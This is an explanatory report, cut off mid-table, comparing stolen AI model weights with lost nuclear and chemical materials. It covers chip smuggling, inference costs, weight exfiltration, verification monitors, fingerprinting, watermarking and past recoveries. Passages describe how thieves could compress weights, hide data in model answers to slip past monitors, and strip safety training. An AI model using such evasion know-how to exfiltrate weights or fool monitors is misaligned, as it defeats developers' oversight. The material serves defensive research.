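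### When the same capability is everywhere

Once a downloadable model can do everything a stolen one can, recovering the stolen copy would achieve very little. The danger remains because far more people now have the same capability, as they would if plutonium went on open sale after some had been stolen.

Tom Uren argued in June 2026, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting access to Mythos protects less than it did if attackers can download something nearly as good. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) later reported that GLM-5.3, a freely available model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Such attacks are possible because the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker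 can study the correction to work out what was wrong.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who follows open models closely, describes October 2026 as the time when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures. A disclosure is not an attack, and defenders found some of those flaws because they were looking harder. Still, it would be odd to call a model stolen in April harmless by October just because anyone could then download a similar one.

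An old model becomes less dangerous if its targets change, for example when software companies fix the flaws it can find. This protects software much better than it protects people. The human body will be no more resistant to nerve agents in ten years, so any help a stolen model can give with making them will be just as useful then.

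## What limits how many people can use a lost item?

A stolen kilogram of plutonium can go into only one bomb, so a theft can supply only a few users. Anyone who gets a copy of a stolen AI model can use it, limited mainly by inference compute, the hardware needed to run it. Today, a criminal gang could afford a server that runs a large model, but running thousands of copies takes billions of dollars' worth of chips.

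### Plenty of bomb material, few holders

The world has plenty of bomb material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the independent expert group IPFM, estimates that there were about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of plutonium separated from used reactor fuel at the start of 2025. The plutonium amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities of 8 kg each. The uranium would add about 46,000 if all of it were weapons-grade, though some is less enriched.

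These counts do not show how many bombs could be made. *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) explains that the IAEA uses significant quantities to plan inspections, and that they allow for material lost during manufacturing. A skilled builder might need less. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, which would double the plutonium count.

Bomb material is hard for most people to get because so few states hold it. In *World nuclear forces* (2026), Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has 680 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and the United States has 476 tonnes, together about 93% of the world total. Countries without nuclear weapons have only about 4 tonnes combined. Separated plutonium is a little more widely spread. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tonnes but keeps most of it in France and Britain.

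Making more enriched uranium or plutonium takes a large industrial plant. Kristensen and Korda list 23 significant enrichment plants in 14 countries, including several that may not be working. Fewer countries have plants for separating plutonium, and these can take decades to build. Japan began building one at Rokkasho in 1993 and now plans to start operating it in 2027.

Material that one party holds is unavailable to everyone else. Kristensen and Korda think Israel may have illicitly acquired about 300 kg of American weapons-grade uranium by 1965, or about eleven significant quantities. If it did, nobody else could build a bomb with that uranium. If two groups of thieves split one significant quantity, each may have too little for a bomb.

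Radioactive sources are physical objects too, but hospitals and factories in most countries use them, so guarding one clinic's source does little to stop a thief, who can try another. Some chemical weapons are even easier to obtain. Water companies disinfect with chlorine and plastics makers use phosgene, so governments can restrict and track these chemicals but cannot keep them out of private hands.

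### Copies without limit

Sastry and colleagues describe trained models as non-rivalrous, the economic term for a good that one person can use while leaving just as much for everyone else. If a thief gives a model's weights to a hundred groups, each has the whole model and the thief still has it too, so a single loss can supply any number of holders. The amount missing is the first thing to ask about stolen plutonium, but it matters very little for model weights, because losing one copy of the file is as bad as losing ten.

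The comparison between AI training and uranium enrichment also fails on this point. Sastry and colleagues describe two parallel chains. In the first, miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and plants enrich it to a low or high level. In the second, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models below or above some level of capability. Governments could monitor every step of both chains.

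The chip supply may even be easier to control, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are only loosely comparable to uranium, since a chip does the processing and so is more like a centrifuge.

Their more serious reservation is that released weights have no nuclear parallel, because weights can be copied. A state has to enrich more uranium to build a second bomb, but a model can be copied without training it again. Controls on chips can therefore hinder someone who wants to train a model much more than they hinder someone who already has the weights.

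### What it takes to run one copy

A model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read weights from memory. Ordinary disks are much too slow for this, so all the weights normally have to fit in the chips' own fast memory. For a model with one trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them:

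8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The model just fits, with 128 GB left over for the text it is processing. Storing each weight in half a byte would cut the file to 500 GB, which fits on four chips, but would make the model somewhat less accurate. Moonshot's larger Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and would need three of these servers at one byte per weight.

Renting is the cheapest way to start. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) reports a price of $13,200 a month for four chips, or about $4.50 per chip per hour. At that rate, the eight-chip server would cost $26,400 a month.

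The purchase price is less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, lists one case of 10,000 H100s, which are older than H200s and have less memory, at $250 million, or $25,000 each. In a larger case, where about half the chips were newer B200s, the average was about $31,000 per chip. An eight-chip H200 server therefore probably costs around $250,000 from the manufacturer, or nine to ten months' rent. On the black market it could cost one and a half to two times as much.

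| Servers, each running one copy | Chips | Rent per month | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $26,400 | about $250,000 |
| 100 | 800 | $2.6 million | about $25 million |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | $264 million | about $2.5 billion |

One server could serve a small group around the clock, because its chips can read the weights once and use them to work on several people's requests together. It is still poor value for most honest users. The firm in Downing's article found that its four rented chips cost about twice as much as its bill for Claude, because a large AI company spreads the cost of each server over many customers. A thief pays the extra cost to avoid the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

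A violent group with money could easily afford $26,400 a month. Aum Shinrikyo reportedly spent $30 million on its sarin plant, enough to cover more than 90 years of rent for this server. One server would do if the danger lies in a few good answers about making a weapon.

A state or company that wants to run thousands of copies at once, for example to search a whole country's software for flaws, must pay much more. A small group with the same weights could try the same attacks but would get through far fewer targets in a month. Hardware therefore limits the scale of misuse more than it limits the number of people who can misuse a model.

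### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have got around these controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The central estimate is enough for roughly 80,000 servers like the one in the example. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

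The largest case so far involves servers worth about $2.5 billion. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a co-founder of an American server maker and two associates sold them to a company in Southeast Asia, which secretly sent many of them on to China. It alleges that servers worth at least $510 million went there within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the group tried to fool inspectors by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. These are still allegations. By Epoch AI's count, the $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips, enough for the 10,000 copies in the table.

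Epoch AI also cites reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. As with the missing uranium at Apollo, the 50,000-chip gap does not show where the chips went or whether anyone smuggled them.

Prosecutors have brought more cases in 2026. In August, Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers with newer B300 chips (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). Each server can hold a model about twice the size of the one in the example. US authorities have also arrested a California business owner accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

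Trade records suggest that the arrests cover only part of the traffic. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain by the usual mismatches between two countries' customs figures. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the US Commerce Department has since said it will require licences, with some exceptions, for advanced-chip shipments to five countries.

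Many users can rent chips instead of smuggling them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American companies and their customers bought AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available for rent. The eight-chip server is less than a millionth of that rental supply. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China, with some restrictions on who they are and what they do.

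Chips can also change hands several times. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Each new lease makes it harder for the original seller to know who is using the chips.

A cloud company could refuse a suspicious customer who wants 80,000 chips, but it would have much more trouble spotting one who wants eight, because thousands of ordinary businesses place the same order.

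Computing power is also growing much faster than the stock of bomb material. The Soviet Union stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1988, the United States stopped producing it for any purpose in 1992, and only a few states still produce bomb material for weapons. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months.

### How long the cost stays a barrier

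The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test scores with the lowest price available for each model. Among the models that gave the best value, the cost of reaching a given score in science or mathematics fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Part of this drop came from competition between sellers, which doesn't lower costs for a thief who runs a model privately.

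After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. Cheaper hardware contributed a factor of about 1.3, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The same paper puts the algorithmic gain on one science test at 3.22 times a year, but with a 90% range from 1.5 to nearly 7. On the central figures, the two effects together cut the cost by a factor of about 3.9 a year:

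cost after t years = cost today / 3.9^t

After three years, the work that needs a $26,400-a-month server today would cost about $450 a month.

Someone who keeps using a stolen file unchanged would save much less. Gundlach and colleagues count new model designs, better training data and distillation as better algorithms, and all of these produce a different set of weights. Someone running the old weights would still benefit from cheaper hardware and some improvements in the software that runs them. With the hardware gain alone, the monthly cost after three years would still be about $12,000. To get the rest of the saving, the thief would have to distil the stolen model into a smaller one or switch to a newer model that someone else has published.

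Smaller models can need much less memory. DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion weights, which did well on competition mathematics, needs 32 GB at one byte per weight, less than a quarter of one H200's memory. But a small model that matches a large one on mathematics may know far less about other subjects. A mixture of experts, another common design, uses only some of its weights for each token. This reduces the computation but not the memory, because the next token may need different weights.

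*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) estimates that the effective size of the model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold each year, so the models that users with little money can run eventually catch up with the best ones. That rate is probably too high, because it relies on earlier price estimates that were much higher than what Gundlach and colleagues found for 2024 and 2025. Even at half that rate, hardware would not keep today's abilities out of reach for long.

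However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and used more tokens on each problem. A thief may therefore need more hardware to run the best model of 2027 than the best model of 2026.

The cost is therefore a more useful barrier against a newly stolen model than the rapid fall in prices suggests. If an unreleased model's general advantage over free models lasts about seven months, the cost of matching it would fall by only a little over half in that time, even at the full rate of 3.9-fold a year. A group that is far from affording the hardware on the day of the theft will probably still be unable to afford it when a free model catches up.

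## How is a loss noticed, and how is the lost item found?

Nuclear plants notice missing material mainly by measuring what they hold and comparing it with their records. This works for objects they can count, but in a plant that handles large quantities of liquids and powders, it can miss the theft of enough material for a bomb. The method cannot reveal that an AI model has been copied. A developer has to detect the model's weights as they leave its systems or recognise the copy when it turns up later.

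### Balancing the books

A plant that handles uranium or plutonium closes its books at regular intervals, like a shop taking stock. Staff measure everything on the site and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and ends with 517 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. That doesn't prove theft, because every figure is a measurement with some error, and some material always sticks to pipes and filters.

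The loss of a warhead or sealed fuel rod is easier to notice, because a count has no measurement error. Nobody counted the warheads in the bunker at Minot in 2007, though a count would have shown at once that six were missing.

Errors matter most in the largest plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant should eventually separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% at plants of this kind:

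8,000 kg × 1% = 80 kg

The measurement error is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a theft, while accepting a false alarm in 5% of years without one, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the error, or 263 kg.

Checking the inventory against the records every month helps detect a sudden theft. A month's throughput is 667 kg, so the error falls to 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. Monthly checks help less against someone who takes a little each month. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel, and the error for the year is about 23 kg. But if a scale always reads 1% too low, the errors add up to 80 kg over the year. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras, which can show that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement.

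An accident at the THORP plant in Sellafield, England, shows that a shortfall can take months to discover. A broken pipe spilled about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed room. The fuel contained roughly 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, none of which left the building. The leak had probably begun by the summer of 2004. Staff confirmed it with a camera in April 2005, after the plant's accounts had shown a discrepancy.

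For an AI model, the same equation gives zero even after a theft, because copying leaves the developer's file in place. The nearest substitute is a log of every time someone reads or moves the weights, but an intruder with enough control of the system may be able to avoid or alter it.

### Detecting radiation and chemical agents

Many gamma-ray detectors contain a crystal that gives off a flash of light when a gamma ray hits it. The brightness of the flash shows the ray's energy, and each radioactive substance emits rays at characteristic energies. An operator can therefore tell caesium-137 from the natural radioactivity in a lorry full of bananas or ceramic tiles, both of which set off simpler alarms.

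Caesium is easy to find because it decays quickly. A gram of it produces about 40 million times as many decays per second as a gram of uranium-235. Its gamma rays also penetrate well. A centimetre of lead lets through more than a quarter of them, but only about one in a million of the main gamma rays from uranium-235. Uranium is also dense enough to block most of its own radiation, so a detector mostly picks up rays from the outermost millimetre. For any source, a detector ten times as far away receives a hundredth of the rays.

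Neutron detectors are good at finding plutonium. A common type is a tube of helium-3 gas, which captures neutrons and produces an electrical pulse for each one. Neutrons pass easily through lead, but water and plastic slow them down. Eight kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium emits roughly half a million neutrons a second. A significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium emits only a few dozen, too few to stand out from the natural background.

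In 2002 and again in 2003, ABC News shipped about 7 kg of depleted uranium, a leftover of enrichment, to the United States in a lead-lined pipe. It got past customs both times. Depleted uranium is useless for a bomb, but the scientists who lent it argued that shielded weapons-grade uranium would have been about as hard to spot. Port inspectors can also X-ray the container, and if the lead shielding shows up as a dense block, they can open it. This works at a port because the cargo has to pass the inspector, but it is much less useful for searching a city.

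Chemical weapons emit no radiation, and a sealed shell may release no vapour, so searchers usually look first for metal, with magnetic sensors on land and sonar at sea. To identify a shell's contents without opening it, a specialist can fire neutrons through the steel and measure the gamma rays that come back. Phosphorus suggests a nerve agent, chlorine and sulphur together suggest mustard, and arsenic suggests lewisite.

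If a chemical agent has leaked, handheld instruments can identify many vapours within seconds, though solvents and fuels sometimes cause false readings. Laboratory tests are slower but more reliable. Laboratories separate a sample into its components, break each one into charged fragments and compare the fragments' masses with those of known chemicals. They can also detect the products an agent leaves when it breaks down. Sarin leaves one that hardly anything else produces, so a soil sample can show that sarin was present even after it has all broken down or dispersed.

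### Limiting what leaves the building

The weights of a large model are easier to catch in transit than most stolen data because the file is so big. The model with one trillion weights in the earlier example takes up 1,000 GB, or 8,000 gigabits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second:

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A thief could finish copying a 1,000 GB file before anyone reads the first alert. If the developer limits the server to sending out 10 GB a day, copying the file takes 100 days.

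Such a limit is practical because text takes up little space. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study of how thieves might shrink a model before moving it, assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 10 GB a day is enough for more than 300,000 users. But a service with 100 million users would send 3,000 GB a day, three times the size of the model, so the limit has to apply to each server or group of servers.

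Pictures and video make the limit much harder to set. The same study estimates that a user who also receives images, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video needs more than 38,000 times as much data as one who only reads text. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate machines from the software that produces the final video, so that little more than text has to leave the machines holding the weights.

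The paper's main finding is that a thief could compress a model 16- to 100-fold with little loss of quality, which would cut the time needed to send it out from months to days, leaving defenders less time to notice. A thief can compress a model further than a company that needs to run the compressed version, because the thief can accept a slow and expensive process to restore it afterwards.

The lower end of that range has better support. It comes from a test on a model with only 1.5 billion weights, whose score on a general knowledge exam fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. The upper end is based mostly on how closely a larger model's compressed weights resembled the originals, without a full test of what the model could still do. The 16-fold figure is relative to a file with two bytes per weight, so the one-byte file in the example would shrink about eightfold, and the 100 days would become 12 or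 13.

A shorter theft also gives the developer less time to notice. If the chance of catching the thief on any one day is p, and the theft takes T days, then:

chance that the theft succeeds = (1 − p)^T

With a 1% chance of detection each day, a 100-day theft succeeds 37% of the time and a 13-day theft 88% of the time. To offset compression, a developer has to lower the limit or improve its detection.

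### Checking answers for hidden data

A limit on the data leaving a server cannot be zero, because the server has to answer its users. An intruder who controls the server might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this.

A developer can check a language model's answers for hidden data by generating them again. The model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. A second computer with the same weights, question and seed should therefore choose the same tokens. The developer logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted computer re-runs a random sample of them. If someone has altered an answer to carry hidden data, it will not match the re-run.

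Honest answers don't always match either. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and occasionally this tips the choice between two tokens that were almost tied. In the experiments this affected only about 2% of tokens. The check therefore has to accept any token that rounding could explain, which leaves a thief a little room. The room has a strict upper limit:

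hidden bits per token ≤ log₂(number of tokens the check would accept)

Whatever method the thief uses, the limit is zero where the check would accept only one token and one bit where it would accept two.

On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the amount of data a thief could smuggle out in answers to less than 0.5% of what it would be without checking. For a 1,000 GB model on a service that sends out about that much data each day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a company that handles billions of tokens. The extra computing seems manageable, since checking a finished answer is several times more efficient than writing one, and only a sample needs checking.

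The guarantee covers only this route. It no longer holds if the intruder has also taken over the checking computer or the logs, and it does nothing about an employee who copies the weights to a laptop or walks out with a disk. It also does not specify how many odd tokens should trigger an alarm. This is a serious practical problem, because a patient thief may never send an answer that looks clearly wrong, and a company that reacts to every odd token will eventually flag a server that has not been compromised.

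*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up evidence across many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a kind of mismatch that is rare in normal traffic, and otherwise stays level or falls. The alarm sounds at 200. A theorem from 1939 shows that if the traffic is honest, the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that level. Adding 0.5% for the possibility that the researchers misjudged normal traffic, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, even if the monitor runs for years.

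The monitor was tested on four models against two simulated intruders. The weaker intruder, who did not know the seed, set off the alarm in every trial, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. When the stronger intruder, who knew the seed, leaked data, the monitor caught some of the leaks but missed some of the slowest within the 250 answers of each trial.

The leaks it missed carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need more than 260 trillion tokens to move 1,000 GB. That is about 17 times as many tokens as GPT-4's training budget would have bought at RAND's price. Stealing a whole model this way looks impractical, though Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such a leak could still carry a small secret.

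They also tried the 2025 paper's rule, sounding an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It raised alarms on nearly all the honest traffic and missed the weaker intruder completely. The earlier paper had not recommended using the rule that way, but the result suggests that judging tokens one at a time is not enough. The new monitor's guarantee lapses if users start asking different kinds of questions or the company changes its software, and the company then has to measure normal traffic again.

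Neither system would have caught the LLaMA or Miqu leaks, in which nothing had to leave the developer's servers in secret.

### Recognising a stolen model

If the weights leak, the owner may still be able to recognise them. A checksum identifies only an exact copy, and most people who use a leaked model modify it, so researchers have looked for fingerprints that survive modification.

Researchers with full access to a suspect model are now very good at telling whether it is related to another model. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), Tang, Wu and colleagues fed the same 200 pieces of text to pairs of models and compared how strongly each layer changed its input. The test correctly sorted all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs. It also recognised six versions of Meta's Llama 2 after extensive further training on subjects such as finance and programming.

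Older methods did worse in the same comparison. Two that compare the models' weights never matched unrelated models, but they missed 6% to 8% of the related pairs. Three that compare patterns inside the network as it processes text mistook most of the unrelated models for related ones. Tang and colleagues think this happens because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. An owner relying on one of these three methods could easily accuse an innocent competitor.

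A thief who runs a service on stolen weights is unlikely to let anyone inspect the model, but the owner can still ask it questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a test that uses multiple-choice questions the original model gets wrong in an unusual way, and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. With 40 questions, the method identified 87.8% of related pairs of models while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated pairs. Four rival methods identified between 7% and 19% of related pairs.

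A 1% error rate is too high for a wide search. An owner who tested 10,000 unrelated services would get about 100 false matches and would have to investigate each one. Zhang and colleagues say that a match should not be the only basis for an accusation. They also did not test the method against a thief who tries to avoid recognition, for example by changing how the model answers questions of this type.

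Another method relies on the developer being the only one who knows the order of the model's training text. Models retain text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested the method on more than 40 models that others had derived from open ones. In all but six cases, the match with the original training order was so close that it would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million tries. The method can also identify a model from its writing alone. This takes a few hundred tokens with retraining, or several hundred thousand without it.

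Further training affects some fingerprints much more than others. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one type that relies on the internal pattern that appears when a model refuses a request. In a test on 76 derived models, this fingerprint survived fine-tuning, merging and compression, but weakened when someone had deliberately broken the model's safety training. This matters because a thief who wants help with a weapon will probably break the safety training first.

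### Marks planted in advance

A developer can also plant a mark in the model before anything goes missing. The usual way to watermark AI text is to have the software that picks each token slightly favour certain words. A thief will run the weights with different software, so a mark that still works after a theft has to be in the weights themselves.

Watermarks and fingerprints planted in AI models have often been fragile. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the existing methods for downloadable models and concluded that none was durable against common modifications. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that the detection rate for some planted fingerprints fell to about zero after ordinary fine-tuning.

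Newer watermarks last longer. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) alter the last layer of the network so that the model favours different sets of words in different contexts. After they trained a watermarked model further to follow instructions, a very common modification, their detector still recognised all of its news-style text but only about 70% of its answers to instructions. The detector also recognised 79% to 91% of texts that another AI model had rewritten. Every watermark they tested weakened as they trained the watermarked models on more ordinary web text, though theirs held up best.

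The method works only if the developer never releases the unmarked weights, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and find the mark.

A mark can also show which copy leaked. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, long enough to record where and when the developer made that copy. Adding the message took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after further training. They did not test whether someone who knew about the mark could remove it, but they still consider it the most attractive of the defences they studied because it requires so few resources.

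Mistral may have traced the Miqu leak in a similar way, since the leaked copy carried a watermark. If Mistral had marked each customer's copy differently, the mark alone would have identified the customer. The company did not explain how its watermark worked, and it may also have had other evidence, such as a record of who had received that version.

Mistral had built the model by further training Meta's Llama 2, so a fingerprint test might well have traced it to Meta. A model's fingerprint shows which model it was built from, but finding the source of a leak requires a different mark in each copy.

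### Copies that nobody publishes

All these tests need a file, a service that answers questions or a piece of text to examine. Someone who runs a stolen model on their own computer and keeps the answers private provides none of these. The electricity the computer uses and the heat it gives off don't show which model is running. A private copy of a model has no signal equivalent to the gamma rays whose energy identifies caesium. If the person running it disconnects the computer from the internet, there is no traffic to intercept either.

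Electricity use does indicate how large a computing operation is. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly what an electric shower uses. One such server can run a copy of a large model and would fit in an ordinary office. Ten thousand of them would draw about 100 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. A site that size needs a power contract, building permits and a cooling plant, and it usually shows up in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide were that large in 2023, though there must be many more by now.

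A government could therefore find most of the places where someone might run thousands of copies of a stolen model, except those built underground or inside another industrial plant. It would not know which models were running there. To find out, it would need operators to monitor and report on their customers' work, which raises privacy concerns, and an operator that had stolen the model would have a strong reason to lie.

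## How have lost materials been recovered, and what could take the place of recovery for AI?

Governments have recovered lost or abandoned nuclear and chemical materials by searching for them, buying them, or threatening whoever held them. Each recovery ended with an object that someone could lock away or destroy. A thief who returns an AI model's stolen weights may have kept a copy, so the owner can rarely be sure of regaining sole control. Developers and governments can try to make copies harder to get, harder to run, or less harmful. Most of these measures work only if the developer takes them before losing the weights.

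### Searching with detectors

In 1974 an extortionist threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the authorities paid $200,000. It was a hoax, but the scientists sent to look for the bomb were badly prepared. The United States then set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, staffed mostly by volunteers from its weapons laboratories. Its members carry detectors through a city in vans and helicopters and follow up unusual readings on foot. By the early 2000s the team had assessed more than 100 threats and deployed for about 30 of them. None involved a real bomb, so nobody knows how well the team would do at finding a stolen one, especially one made of shielded uranium.

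The team took part in a search in 1978, after a Soviet satellite with a small nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. American and Canadian searchers covered about 124,000 square kilometres. They found fragments that could have given someone a dangerous radiation dose within hours, but recovered at most about 1% of the reactor's fuel. Canada billed the Soviet Union about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million.

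Searches go much better when people know what is missing and roughly where. In January 2023, a caesium-137 capsule 8 millimetres long fell off a lorry in Western Australia, somewhere on a 1,400-kilometre journey from a Rio Tinto mine. Workers noticed it was missing on 25 January, when they unpacked the gauge that should have contained it. A week later, a search vehicle travelling at 70 km/h detected its radiation, and searchers found the capsule two metres from the road.

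A source can also be harder to collect than to find. The workers who recovered the two strontium sources near Lia in Georgia in 2002 took turns because none of them could safely spend more than about 40 seconds close to the sources.

### Buying bomb material

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left highly enriched uranium from an abandoned submarine project at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. The plant's director offered to sell it, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. In March 1994 an American diplomat and a nuclear engineer took samples at the plant, which were about 90% uranium-235.

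That autumn, in an operation called Project Sapphire, 31 Americans spent four weeks packing the uranium into 448 containers. They worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute in Washington. Lorries took the containers to the airport at 3 a.m. on a freezing November night, as Kassenova (2022) recounts in *Project Sapphire*, and American military aircraft flew them out. RFE/RL gives the total as 581 kg:

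581 kg × 90% ≈ 523 kg of uranium-235, or about 21 significant quantities

By most accounts, the United States paid Kazakhstan around $25 million in money and goods, or about $1.2 million per significant quantity. At least one other buyer was probably interested. RFE/RL reports that the Americans found crates of beryllium, a metal used in some warheads, addressed to Tehran but never sent.

The uranium went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to be blended down, which means mixing it with uranium that contains much less uranium-235. About 26 kg of natural uranium dilutes 1 kg of this material to 4% uranium-235, a typical level for power-station fuel. Anyone who wanted to make a bomb from the mixture would have to enrich it again.

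Governments have used similar deals to recover research reactor fuel. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied highly enriched uranium to reactors in dozens of countries. In August 2002, 48 kg of this uranium, enriched to about 80%, went from the Vinča institute near Belgrade to Russia. That is roughly one and a half significant quantities. Serbia also wanted help with its used fuel, and a private charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, promised $5 million for this because the American government could not easily pay for it. American officials say they have removed or disposed of more than seven tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from other countries.

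A country that gives up highly enriched uranium fuel can often keep the reactor that used it. An American government document archived by The American Presidency Project describes work to convert Kazakhstan's last three such reactors to fuel unsuitable for bombs.

### Iraq's rockets and Syria's stockpile

In 2005 and 2006, the Central Intelligence Agency and American troops in Iraq bought and destroyed at least 400 old rockets that Iraq had made in the 1980s to carry nerve agent. The rockets came from a single Iraqi seller, according to Mercer, in *CIA Purchase of Iraqi CW*. Guion, in *CIA 'bought chemical weapons from a secret seller in Iraq'*, reports that some still held sarin, while others were empty or held a harmless liquid. The price is not public. Buying weapons can encourage people to make more, but nobody in Iraq was still making these rockets, so every purchase reduced the number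 left.

Removing Syria's declared chemical weapons was a much larger job. States normally destroy such weapons at home, but the OPCW thought this too risky during a civil war. No country would take the whole stockpile, so the United States fitted an old cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*, with equipment that breaks down chemical agents by reacting them with water and other chemicals, as Walker (2014) describes in *Syrian Chemical Weapons Destruction*.

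The chemicals left the port of Latakia in 19 shipments between January and June 2014. Syria missed the original deadline of 5 February, saying the roads were not safe enough. The last 7.2% left on 23 June, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria. The ship *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals in 42 days at sea, and plants in Finland, Britain and the United States dealt with most of the rest. By 20 October, 98% of the declared 1,308 tonnes had been destroyed.

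The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the owner to pay for destruction, but Syria said it could not afford to. Other governments had put almost $65 million into a trust fund by October 2014. Walker thinks the ships and their escorts must have brought the total to several hundred million dollars. A total of $300 million would be about $230,000 per tonne.

The OPCW had never done anything like its mission in Syria. Trapp (2015) writes in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* that 16 years of routine inspections had left the organisation with habits unsuited to a war zone, and that everyone it sent to Syria had volunteered. Its inspectors confirmed that 13 production, mixing and filling facilities had been destroyed. But they could supervise the removal only of what Syria had declared, and later finds showed that Syria had kept some weapons.

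### Why getting a model back is different

All these recoveries involved a finite number of objects. In Kazakhstan, Iraq and Syria, there was also a holder to bargain with, who no longer had an item after handing it over. The new owner could weigh it, test it and watch its destruction.

A thief may be willing to bargain over an AI model too, but payment does not remove the thief's ability to use it. The developer also rarely knows how many copies exist. Suppose it can recover or destroy any one copy with probability p, and success with one copy doesn't affect the chances for the others. For n copies:

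chance of recovering them all = pⁿ

With p = 0.9, the results are:

| Copies | Chance of recovering all | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
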